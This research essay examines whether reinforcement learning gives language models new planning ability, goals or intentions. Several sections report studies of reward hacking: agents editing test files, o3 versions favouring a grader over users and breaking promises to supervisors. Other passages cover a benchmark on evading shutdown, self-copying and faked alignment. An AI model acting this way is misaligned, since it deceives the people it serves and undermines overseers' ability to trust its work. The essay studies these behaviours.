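A model's pass@256 can fall even if RL taught it something new, because it may learn to solve some problems while losing the ability to solve others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains why the losses are likely to outnumber the gains. In typical training, a model makes eight attempts at each problem. If it succeeds once, its success rate is probably near 1/8, which would almost certainly be enough to solve the problem within 256 attempts. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can still narrow the range of answers the model gives, which may make it fail on other problems.

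Chen and colleagues then trained a model only on problems that it had failed in all eight attempts. Since every attempt was wrong, the updates could only make wrong answers less likely, which shifts probability towards answers the model had rarely tried. On difficult tests, pass@256 rose above the starting model's. They also found that after ordinary RL, the model could solve some problems that the starting model had failed 256 times, but failed a larger number that the starting model had solved. Some of these gains may be luck, since a model with a 0.2% chance on each attempt would fail all 256 about 60% of the time. The experiment with failed problems is better evidence because it raised the total number of problems solved.

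*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that the losses fall mainly on problems the base model rarely solves. It suggests that RL can commit a model to a common wrong approach before the model has tried the rare correct one. In the four-node graph, the equivalent would be settling on a route before trying the alternative.

Better training can reduce these losses. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems at the edge of a model's ability, trains the model on them with a teacher's guidance, and then uses RL to consolidate what it has learned. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose above the base model's in three model families. Because the teacher supplies some of the new ideas, this result supports combining imitation with RL rather than using RL alone.

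Agents might benefit more from RL than models that answer in one go, because the result of one action can make new actions possible. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* with questions such as the nationality of a film's director, where the agent has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality. They trained an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on the same 200 problems, once by RL and once by imitation. They then gave the original model and both trained versions 64 attempts at each of 100 new questions of this kind. The original model solved 77 questions, the RL-trained version 81 and the imitation-trained version 73.

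The RL model and the starting model differed on only six questions, of which the RL model solved five and the starting model solved one. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 22% of the time. The evidence for a difference between RL and imitation is stronger. Those two models differed on ten questions, of which the RL model solved nine, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. Imitation also made the model's searches much less varied, cutting the average number of different search sequences in 64 attempts from 40 to 15, while RL raised it slightly to 46.

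Zhai and colleagues say that RL expanded what the agent could do, but they attribute this to reweighting, meaning that the model used its existing strategies in better proportions. RL didn't teach it to carry out longer chains of searches. On a single attempt, the trained agent scored 33.5%, slightly below the 36.3% the agent scored without RL. This small experiment therefore doesn't fit the usual pattern, in which RL improves reliability but narrows coverage.

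*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL produces new abilities by improving steps the model can already perform. As in Lawsen's calculation about the Tower of Hanoi, the chance of completing a chain of steps without an error falls very quickly as the chain gets longer. Suppose a plan needs 50 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, independently of the others. It will produce the whole plan about once in 70,000 attempts. If RL on shorter problems raises its accuracy on each step to 99%, it will succeed about 60% of the time. The model can then complete plans it would almost never have completed before, even though none of the individual steps is new.

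Whether reinforcement learning gives a model new planning ability or makes its existing ability more reliable matters less than it first seems. A base model gives nearly every text some tiny probability, so in principle it could produce almost any plan, but it may need an unrealistic number of attempts. Extra attempts help only when somebody can check the results before acting on them. For example, a checker can pick the one valid Blocksworld plan out of 256, but software that books travel can't buy 255 wrong tickets before it buys the right one.

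### Knowing when to use a skill

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested the idea that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning skills it already has. They sorted the sentences in reasoning models' chains of thought into between 5 and 15 kinds, according to the network's internal activity, to identify steps such as setting a subgoal, checking an intermediate result and backtracking. For each kind, they found a pattern for steering the base model towards that behaviour.

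They then had the base model write solutions to mathematics problems while the reasoning model processed the same text. Whenever the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's activity determined which pattern to add. The researchers steered the base model on only about 5–12% of tokens and never changed its weights. Steering closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models when the reasoning models had been trained purely by RL, but only 11% when they had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1.

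Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mostly teaches a model when to use skills from pretraining, whereas imitating a stronger model can install new ones. The claim about imitation agrees with Yue and colleagues' result on distillation. The claim about RL needs some caution, because the patterns came from training the base model to match the reasoning model's next tokens, and the reasoning model was used to choose among them throughout. The steering could therefore have carried over some of what RL had taught. Still, a handful of fixed patterns can't contain the solutions to hundreds of problems, so the base model must have supplied most of the working.

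Knowing when to backtrack or set a subgoal is also a large part of planning. If RL teaches a model to stop and reconsider at the right moment, a model that seldom planned may start to, even though RL adds no new kind of step. Nobody has shown this directly for planning tasks, because the tests of steering used mathematics.

### Knowing the right action and not taking it

A model can also work out what to do and then do something else. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied this by having Google's Gemma2 models choose among buttons that gave different average rewards. A good player has to try unfamiliar buttons as well as press the best one found so far. A standard method scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus, then picks the button with the highest score. The bonus is larger for buttons the player has pressed less often.

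The researchers asked the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right button in its calculations 87% of the time. But in those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

Under the definition of planning used here, a model in this position has only part of what planning requires, because it represents which action is best but that representation doesn't determine what it does. The same was true of the Qwen models that anticipated the right number of dogs and still wrote the wrong verb. RL is a natural remedy because the reward depends on which button the model presses, and a correct calculation alone earns no reward.

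Schmied and colleagues applied RL to the two smaller models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and both chose better buttons. The smallest also tried more buttons, though still too few. They conclude that RL narrows the gap between knowing and doing, but their main evidence is indirect. They measured the gap in one model and trained two others, whose scores could also have improved because they calculated better.

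Unlike the button task, which is a bandit problem, noughts and crosses involves looking ahead, since each move changes the board. Before RL, the smallest model averaged 0.15 against an opponent that played at random, on a scale from −1 (losing every game) to 1 (winning every game). After RL, it averaged 0.75. Against a strong search program, it went from losing nearly every game to drawing on average, as long as the prompt listed the legal moves. The game is small enough to learn as a set of habits, so these results are evidence of better play but not necessarily of planning.

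Imitation, as well as RL, worked as a remedy on the button task. Models trained to imitate the standard method's choices did about as well as the method itself. Good examples can evidently teach a model to act on what it knows, but this approach requires having those examples.

### Why successive commercial models can't settle it

The most impressive improvements in planning came between generations of commercial models, such as from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 in Corrêa and colleagues' test. RL very likely contributed, but such comparisons can't measure how much. GPT-5 may also differ from GPT-4.1 in size, architecture, pretraining data and fine-tuning examples, and OpenAI hasn't published enough detail to separate their effects. GPT-5 also writes a long chain of thought before answering, so it uses far more computation on each task.

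Switching a model's reasoning mode on and off doesn't isolate the effect of RL either. Both modes may use the same weights, which RL has already changed, so the comparison mainly measures the benefit of writing more before answering. If the base model learned from reasoning models' text, as K2's did, RL would also look less important than it was.

A fair test compares the same network immediately before and after RL, with the same prompts and the same limit on output length. It also needs a version trained by imitation on the same problems, as in Zhai and colleagues' experiment. A version trained with random rewards is another useful control. Wu and colleagues cite findings that even spurious rewards can improve a model's scores, and that improvement can't have come from learning which answers were right.

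To test planning, researchers should use new tasks with obfuscated names and plans of increasing length, and record success on both one attempt and many. The open models in these studies have at most 32 billion parameters. Only the leading companies can run the whole comparison on a frontier model, because they have the saved networks from before and after RL.

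## What it takes for a model to have a goal

Suppose a developer trains a coding agent with RL, and a customer then asks the agent to fix a bug in a calendar app. People could mean four different things by "the agent's goal":

| Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|
| Training objective: the quantity that training tries to raise or lower | Average reward over many coding tasks, perhaps minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model |
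| Reward: the score for one attempt | 1 if the tests pass, 0 if they fail |
| Instruction: what the prompt asks for | Fix the calendar bug |
| The outcome that the agent's behaviour is organised to bring about | Possibly a working calendar, passing tests or a satisfied customer |

Under the working definition, only an outcome that organises behaviour counts as a goal. Anyone with access to the training code and the prompt can look up the objective, reward and instruction, but nobody writes the goal down, so researchers have to infer it from the agent's behaviour or internal activity.

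An agent that repairs the calendar earns the reward and follows the instruction, so we can't tell from its success which outcome it was pursuing. If it instead edits the test file so that the tests always pass, it earns the reward without doing what the customer asked, which researchers call reward hacking.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues described a network they had trained with RL to play a video game. It earned reward by reaching a coin, which during training always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the network tended to run past it to that end. It had earned high reward throughout training without learning to pursue the coin.

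The AI safety researcher Alex Turner made a general argument of this kind in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. In the policy gradient formula, the reward only sets the size and direction of each update. The network doesn't receive the reward as an input, and nothing in the formula requires the network to represent it. Training strengthens whatever computation led to a rewarded action, which might be careful reasoning about code or a habit of running right. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one. An agent rewarded for eating pizza would meet this definition if it reliably chose the reward over the pizza.

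Turner limits the argument to model-free policy gradient methods such as PPO. GRPO works the same way, so the argument covers much of the RL that developers now apply to language models. The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites the essayist Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. Gwern is clearly right about systems that predict how much reward each action will bring and choose the action with the highest prediction. Shannon's chess program, for example, uses its score for each position to choose its moves.

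A model-free method produced a Sokoban network that plans, and could also produce one that pursues reward. Language models start closer to pursuing reward than that network did, because their pretraining text describes tests, graders and RL itself. A model that works out what the grader is checking can score well on almost any training task, so RL should strengthen the tendency to do this. This is consistent with Turner's account of the mechanism, since thinking about the grader is one of the computations that can lead to reward. His argument shows that RL doesn't have to make a model pursue reward, so we need experiments to find out whether it does.

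### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

If a model is trying to satisfy its grader, its behaviour should change when its beliefs about the grader change. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for this in four versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved during an RL run aimed at capabilities, without safety training.

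To change those beliefs, the researchers fine-tuned the models on thousands of invented documents, such as blog posts and company memos. One copy of a model read that OpenAI's automatic grader preferred one way of building a list in Python and that users preferred another, equally correct way. A second copy read the reverse. Both copies then worked on the same coding tasks. The measure of reward-seeking is

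$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often a model uses style $f$ after reading that the grader prefers $f$ and the other party doesn't, and $R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$ is how often it uses $f$ after reading the opposite. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. (For most comparisons they first converted the rates to log-odds, so that rates near 0% or 100% could be compared fairly with the rest.)

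The documents had to describe a conflict between what the grader liked and what somebody else liked, because a model that learned only the grader's preferences might assume that users shared them. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a model might disbelieve them there or recognise that it was being tested.

Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during the RL run, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, European law. When the conflict in the documents was between two of these other parties, the gaps changed comparatively little, which counts against the explanation that later versions were simply better at absorbing the documents. But the growth was uneven, and the evidence for it was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks.

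Coding style costs the user nothing, so the researchers also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish the task only by breaking the promise. This table shows how often it did:

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the RL run | 40% | 24% |
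| Late in the RL run | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

One transcript, which Højmark and colleagues chose as an illustration, comes close to Turner's pizza example. A user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the prompt showed that a grader rewarded even ones, and a late version of o3 disregarded the user to satisfy the grader. Across their tests of this kind, the two o3 versions aimed their final action at satisfying the grader in 39–42% of transcripts. That is too often to be chance, but not often enough to be the reliable preference in Turner's definition.

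These results are good evidence that RL can make a language model more inclined to pursue what it thinks will be rewarded. But they come from one RL run and mostly short programming tasks, and fine-tuning on the documents may have changed the models in other ways. The results also don't show whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. They don't contradict Turner's explanation of how reward works, but his expectation that trained systems won't primarily pursue reward is much less secure for language models than for the network that ran past the coin.

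### The same cheating under two descriptions

A November 2025 Anthropic study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues examined what else a model learns when training rewards it for cheating. According to Højmark and colleagues' summary of this line of work, rewarding overt reward hacking made models misbehave more in situations unlike those they had trained on. Inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt tells the model to cheat or presents cheating as acceptable, reduced this effect.

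Suppose an agent edits a test file and gets a reward of 1. If the prompt asked for an honest repair, the update strengthens whatever led the agent to put the score ahead of the request. If the prompt said that editing the tests was fine, the update strengthens the tendency to do what the prompt allows. The model can therefore learn different things from the same action and reward. This supports Turner's claim that a reward doesn't determine what a model will pursue. It also fits the view that models can learn to pursue reward, because only the prompt asking for an honest repair gives the agent practice in choosing the grader over the people it works for.

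Inoculation prompting may partly hide the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can confine the bad behaviour to certain contexts without removing it, and a test may not include those contexts.

A lower rate of cheating doesn't reveal a model's goal. A model that wants to do the task properly won't cheat, and neither will one that wants a high score and expects to be caught. Rates of cheating have been changing quickly. In July 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five models tested had cheated on the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tasks. In November, *Scientists Are Finding New Ways to Control AI's Behavior* (Booth, 2026), in TIME, described a promising change to training that discourages cheating. By December, the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat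 on complex tasks, according to *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026).

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett into a formula. Dennett held that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps predict what it does. To score a system, the researchers propose a goal, work out how an agent pursuing that goal would act, and measure how much better this predicts the system's actions than random guessing does.

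They write the proposed goal as a utility function $U$, which gives a number to each outcome. For a single decision, an agent pursuing $U$ in state $s$ takes action $a$ with probability

$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta U(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta U(s,a')}}$$

where $U(s,a)$ is the utility to expect from the action. The number $\beta$ sets how consistently the agent picks better actions, so the formula allows for agents that pursue a goal imperfectly. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is

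$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \pi_\beta(a \mid s) - \log \frac{1}{n}\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the system's actual policy and $n$ is the number of available actions. For a sequence of decisions, the scores add up, and $\pi_\beta$ also takes later consequences into account.

In the researchers' example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right. The proposed utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction uses $\beta = \log 2$, which also gives it an 80% chance of going towards the cheese. The average log probability of that prediction is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because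 avoiding the cheese is just as predictable as getting it.

A system always scores zero for an outcome it can't affect, which agrees with Sutton's objection that a predictor doesn't influence which tokens arrive. Easy goals also produce lower scores. In a small simulated world, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal area from one square per side to four, and the score for reaching it fell. When many behaviors would reach a goal, reaching it is weaker evidence that the system was pursuing it.

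A language model's score depends heavily on which outcomes the researchers consider. Suppose a robot brings whichever drink someone asks for, tea or coffee, and the two requests are equally common. If the utility depends only on the drink, the robot scores 0, because no fixed preference between tea and coffee predicts what it brings. If the utility depends on whether the drink matches the request, the robot scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that researchers must include the instruction when they score agents that take instructions.

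At the other extreme, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest score if the proposed goal is to perform exactly those actions. Scoring a language model on the text it writes would therefore reveal little. The formula also describes behaviour only in the situations the researchers sample. As long as the coin stays at the right-hand end, "get the coin" and "go right" can predict the game-playing network's moves equally well.

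### Ability and effort

A low score could mean that a system isn't pursuing the goal or that it isn't good enough at reaching it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) tries to separate these by measuring how fully models use the abilities they have. Suppose a model can measure blocks accurately when that is its whole task, and can plan a tower when given the measurements. If it guesses the heights instead of measuring them when asked to build the tallest possible tower, it is using less ability than it has. The paper found that goal-directedness in this sense differs from performance and carries over from one task to another.

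Steering experiments on base models suggest that, at least in mathematics, much of the improvement after RL comes from using skills the base model already had.

### A language model in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined tests of behaviour with probes of internal activity in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as it moved through square grids towards a marked goal. The model saw the whole grid as text, reasoned, and moved one square at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open rooms to dense mazes. They used the A* search algorithm to find the optimal moves.

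On the smallest grids, 97.3% of the model's moves were optimal, compared with 78.7% on the largest. Obstacles mattered more than grid size, and the share of optimal moves fell from 100% in open rooms to 66.6% in full mazes. The model also did worse when it was far from the goal, but after controlling for the number of obstacles, distance made much difference only on the larger grids.

Arghal and colleagues then changed the grids without making them harder, by rotating, reflecting, and transposing them and by swapping the start with the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect. A model that relied on a habit such as usually heading right would have done worse on some of the altered grids, so this is evidence that the tested model's moves depended on where the goal was.

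The model also sometimes went for keys it didn't need. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short, it took the one with the useless key 67.3% of the time. The prompt gave it no reason to pick up the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. It could have learned this from pretraining text, so a model's tendency to pursue something the user didn't ask for doesn't necessarily come from RL.

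#### The model's map and plan

The probes tested whether the model represented the grid internally. A small neural network correctly classified about 70% of the squares as wall, open space, goal or the model's own position, based on the model's activity just before it began to reason. A simpler linear probe was correct for at most 39%. The decoded maps were blurred and often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal, but the best guess was on average less than two squares from the actual goal.

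A wrong move might make sense if the model has a wrong picture of the grid. Arghal and colleagues found that, on average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. They conclude that many of the model's failures come from inaccurate beliefs rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but the figure probably overstates how many. In open space, two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so many mistakes will look right even on an incorrect map. Overall, more of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid (about 87%) than on the decoded map (82.5%).

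Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. Before the model reasoned, the probe got the first move right 41.5% of the time and all of the first five right 7.3% of the time. After the model reasoned, accuracy on the first move rose to 66.5%, but accuracy on sequences of five or more moves fell. The accuracy of the decoded map also fell, from 75% to 60%. Reasoning seems to shift the model's activity from the overall route towards the next step.

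Random guessing would get all five moves right only 0.1% of the time, but that is a weak baseline. A probe that could detect only that the goal was somewhere down and to the right could guess between two moves each time and get all five right about 3% of the time. The model's activity therefore contains some information about its later moves, though perhaps not much more than a general direction.

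The researchers also tried to change the model's moves by replacing its internal activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the model was somewhere else. This worked only when they changed every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the model gave its move. Changing a single layer where they had decoded the map with probes had no effect, whereas in the Sokoban network, editing the plan that probes had found changed the route. The behavioural tests are good evidence that GPT-OSS-20B pursued the goal in its prompt, but the probes haven't shown that it used the decoded map or plan to do so.

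### Instrumental goals before and after RL

Some means are useful for almost any end. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips has reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, and so does an AI whose goal is to cure a disease. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. If RL gives models goals, it might also make them more inclined to pursue such means.

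The 2025 paper *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, by Yufei He and colleagues, compares RL-trained models with others on a new benchmark, InstrumentalEval. Its 76 tasks cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deception. Another language model judges whether each answer shows the behaviour being tested.

Such a comparison, like one between successive commercial models, can't isolate the effect of RL because the models differ in other ways. Ordinary chat models are also a poor control group, since many of them were trained with RL from human feedback.

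Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, removed most of these differences by following one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. The table shows the share of its answers that the judge counted as instrumental:

| Stage of training | Instrumental answers (%) |
|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0 |
| After DPO | 38.2 |
| RL, step 50 | 38.2 |
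| RL, step 200 | 46.1 |
| RL, step 800 | 22.4 |
| RL, step 1,375 | 17.1 |
| Final model | 11.8 |

Alparslan and colleagues describe a rise in the share of instrumental answers early in RL, followed by a fall. But most of the rise came from DPO, before RL began. The further increase by step 200 was six tasks out of 76, and at that step a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of answers. The fall is better supported. Compared with the model after supervised fine-tuning, the final model stopped giving instrumental answers on 13 tasks and started on three, and a split this uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. The share also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

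The researchers argue that rewards for correct mathematics and code give a model little reason to preserve itself or deceive anyone. But the model may have become less likely to write such answers without any change in its goals. The researchers also cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens. Reasoning models often write more than that, so some answers may have ended before showing what the model would do.

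The o3 results look very different, but the two studies measured different things. Højmark and colleagues tested whether a model follows its grader when it acts, while InstrumentalEval collects written answers to imagined situations. RL on checkable problems could make a model more likely to pursue a high score and less likely to write about escaping shutdown.

### Telling a trained goal from an instruction

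Many InstrumentalEval prompts give the model a goal. One casts the model as the organiser of a climate conference, makes the conference's success its "ultimate goal", and asks what it would do, including by subtle means, about sceptics who might disrupt the event. A manipulative answer may show only that the model will follow the prompt. The maze study has the same limitation, because its prompt told GPT-OSS-20B where to go.

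A goal that comes from RL should persist across different instructions and depend on what the training rewarded, while a goal that comes from the prompt should change when the prompt does. A developer could test for a goal from RL by making three copies of a model that books travel. One copy gets no further training, another gets RL that rewards cheap trips, and the third gets RL that rewards short ones. The developer then gives all three the same request for a trip to Lisbon.

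Suppose the copy rewarded for cheap trips keeps choosing them even when the customer says money doesn't matter. The developer could then remove the budget airline it normally uses. If the copy keeps trying to book with that airline, it has learned a habit. If it finds a cheap train or a different airport, its behaviour is guided by price. Since the copies differ only in their RL, the prompt can't explain why this one favours cheap trips and the others don't.

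The developer should also tell the untrained copy to save money. If it then searches for bargains as persistently as the trained copy, RL has probably stabilized a goal the model could already adopt rather than created a new one. A fourth copy, trained to imitate examples of cheap bookings, would show whether the goal required RL.

The closest existing evidence comes from another of Højmark and colleagues' experiments. They used a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained with RL on coding tasks, and which had learned to edit the test files. On short Python tasks, extra RL raised the model's average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. The prompts were the same before and after, and the invented documents didn't mention editing tests, so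 the RL had apparently taught gpt-oss-120b something broader than editing tests.

Supervised fine-tuning can also do this. To check their method, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to imitate examples of an agent that tries to please its grader. When the documents set the grader's wishes against users' wishes, this version favoured the grader by 81 points. They caution that so little fine-tuning probably taught surface patterns rather than deep preferences. Even so, by this measure, imitation produced about as strong a preference for the grader's wishes as RL did.

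## What an intention is, and whether a model's states qualify

On Sunday evening Clara decides to go swimming at seven the next morning. She would much rather stay in bed. She has kept only three of her last ten resolutions to swim, so she predicts she probably won't go. But she intends to go, so she sets an alarm, packs a bag and turns down a breakfast meeting. If she sleeps through the alarm, she gets what she wanted and her prediction comes true, but she fails to do what she intended.

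An intention is supposed to make something happen, whereas a prediction is supposed to match what happens. When a language model writes, the two are hard to tell apart because the probabilities that predict the next word are also used to choose it. Similarly, if Clara predicted that she would stay in bed, and the prediction kept her there, her friends couldn't easily tell whether she had predicted it or decided to do it.

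### Intention as commitment

Much of the work on intention in philosophy and AI builds on Michael Bratman's 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*. Bratman distinguishes intentions from desires by their effect on later thinking. Clara can want both to swim tomorrow morning and to sleep in, but she can't sensibly intend both. Once she decides to swim, she stops weighing the two options and doesn't reconsider unless she learns something new, such as that the pool has closed. Her intention also shapes her other plans, since she has to work out how to wake up in time and can't accept a breakfast meeting.

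The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque defined intention in 1990 as "choice with commitment". *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which uses their definition, adds that agents track whether their attempts are succeeding and need not intend every side effect they expect. Clara expects to come home from the pool smelling of chlorine, but she doesn't intend to. If the pool switched to another disinfectant, she wouldn't go looking for chlorine.

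Commitment is useful to people partly because they have little time to think and because others rely on what they say they will do. A machine that could recompute everything at each step would need it less. Shannon's chess program discards its line of play after every move, and this does not make it play worse.

*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, criticises two of Bratman's claims from the standpoint of RL. One is that forming an intention ends deliberation and comes before planning. The other is that it switches a person from thinking about ends to thinking about means. The paper instead defines planning as "simulation of outcomes from future decisions using a model of the environment". To value an action $a$, the agent looks at each situation $s'$ that might follow and weights its value by its probability:

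$$V(a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid a)\, V(s')$$

Suppose Clara values a swim in the fast lane at 10, a swim in the crowded slow lane at 4 and staying in bed at 6. If she takes the bus, she has an 80% chance of arriving before the fast lane fills up, so the trip is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8. If she cycles, the chance is 20%, and the trip is worth 5.2. She should therefore swim if the buses are running and stay in bed if they aren't. In this calculation she can't choose the end first and the means afterwards, because whether she should go depends on how she would get there.

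This is a good objection to any account on which people fix their ends before they consider the means. But Bratman could accept that people check whether a plan is feasible before adopting it. The calculation also doesn't explain why Clara refrains from repeating it at midnight, or when the alarm rings and bed seems worth 9. An agent that reran the simulation at every step would be planning in the paper's sense but would have no commitments.

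The paper mentions an RL concept that is closer to commitment, called an option. An option is a bundle of small actions that an agent selects as a unit. An agent that selects "get a drink" carries out the routine until it reaches a stopping condition, without choosing again for each arm movement.

More RL could give a language model commitments of this kind if changing course reduced its reward. An agent that has moved half a database to a new format may lose its reward if it abandons the job, so training would favour finishing. If reconsidering doesn't reduce the reward, training doesn't discourage it. Developers could test for commitment by mentioning a slightly better method midway through a task. An agent that replans at every step will compare the two methods, while a committed agent will usually carry on without comparing them.

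### A test of what an agent meant to cause

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, set aside intentions for the future and define the intention with which an agent acts. An agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome anyway would have made some other action just as good. In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the insurance pays $50,000 and the garage was worth $20,000, so the fire leaves Bob $30,000 better off. The test asks how well he would do without lighting the fire if somebody guaranteed one of its results:

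| Result guaranteed without Bob lighting the fire | Bob's gain | As good as $30,000? | Did he intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insurance payment | $50,000 | Yes | Yes |
| The destruction of Alice's car | $0 | No | No |
| The burning of the garage, which triggers the payment | $30,000 | Yes | Yes, as a means |

In symbols, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[\,U_{Y_\pi \mid W}\,\big]$$

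The left side is the utility the agent expects from its actual policy $\pi$. The right side is the utility it would expect from an alternative policy $\hat\pi$ if the outcomes in $Y$ stayed as they are under $\pi$. $W$ is the set of circumstances in which those outcomes are guaranteed. The agent intended the outcomes in $Y$ if the inequality holds and would fail for any smaller $Y$ or $W$. Without that last requirement, Bob would count as intending both the payment and the wrecked car, since guaranteeing both also makes the fire pointless.

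Keeping $W$ small excludes lucky successes. Ward and colleagues describe a recommendation algorithm that earns reward for the time a user spends watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, and the algorithm still gets its reward. It didn't intend this, because the app would have kept playing whatever the algorithm had recommended.

The definition depends on what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues borrow the case of Louis, who sets out to kill his uncle, loses control of his car on the way and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis caused the death he had planned, but he didn't intend to cause it through that accident.

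Since outsiders can't read an AI system's beliefs and utilities, Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test, in which an observer guarantees an outcome and watches whether the system's policy changes. They prove that the two definitions agree if the system responds optimally to every such change and switches policy only when it gains by switching. The RL-trained network that ran past the coin fails the test, because it kept going to the end of the level even when the coin was directly in front of it. Another network, trained on levels with coins in many places, passes because it stopped heading for the end once it had the coin. The more varied training made the difference, and more RL of the kind the first network received wouldn't have helped.

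Ward and colleagues then applied the test to GPT-4. In one conversation, a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to get medical attention. In another test, GPT-4 was prompted to get the user to say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit, kept hinting when the user said "apple", and stopped when the user said "banana".

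A third conversation shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until it read "C-4", much as Louis didn't recognise his uncle. Or the word may have led GPT-4 to give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. Either way, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make C-4.

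The ambulance conversation has a similar weakness. A base model that predicted a careful doctor's replies should also change its answer, because doctors give different advice once an ambulance is coming. The test shows that GPT-4's replies depended on the outcome, but not whether the intention was GPT-4's or belonged to the kind of adviser it was imitating. Running the same conversations on the base model would at least show what the later training added.

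The behavioural test is also easy to pass. A thermostat switches off the heating if someone else warms the room, so it would count as intending the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say that it fits a system better the more closely that system resembles a rational agent.

Despite these weaknesses, the test is useful for distinguishing means from habits. Arghal and colleagues' maze experiment comes close to applying it to a key that opens a locked door. When the door was removed, GPT-OSS-20B usually left the key alone, which is consistent with fetching it to open the door. When the model still collected the key, it can't have been to open the door. RL that penalised wasted steps would probably make such detours rarer, but so might training the model to imitate an agent that never makes them.

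### Directing an action or only registering it

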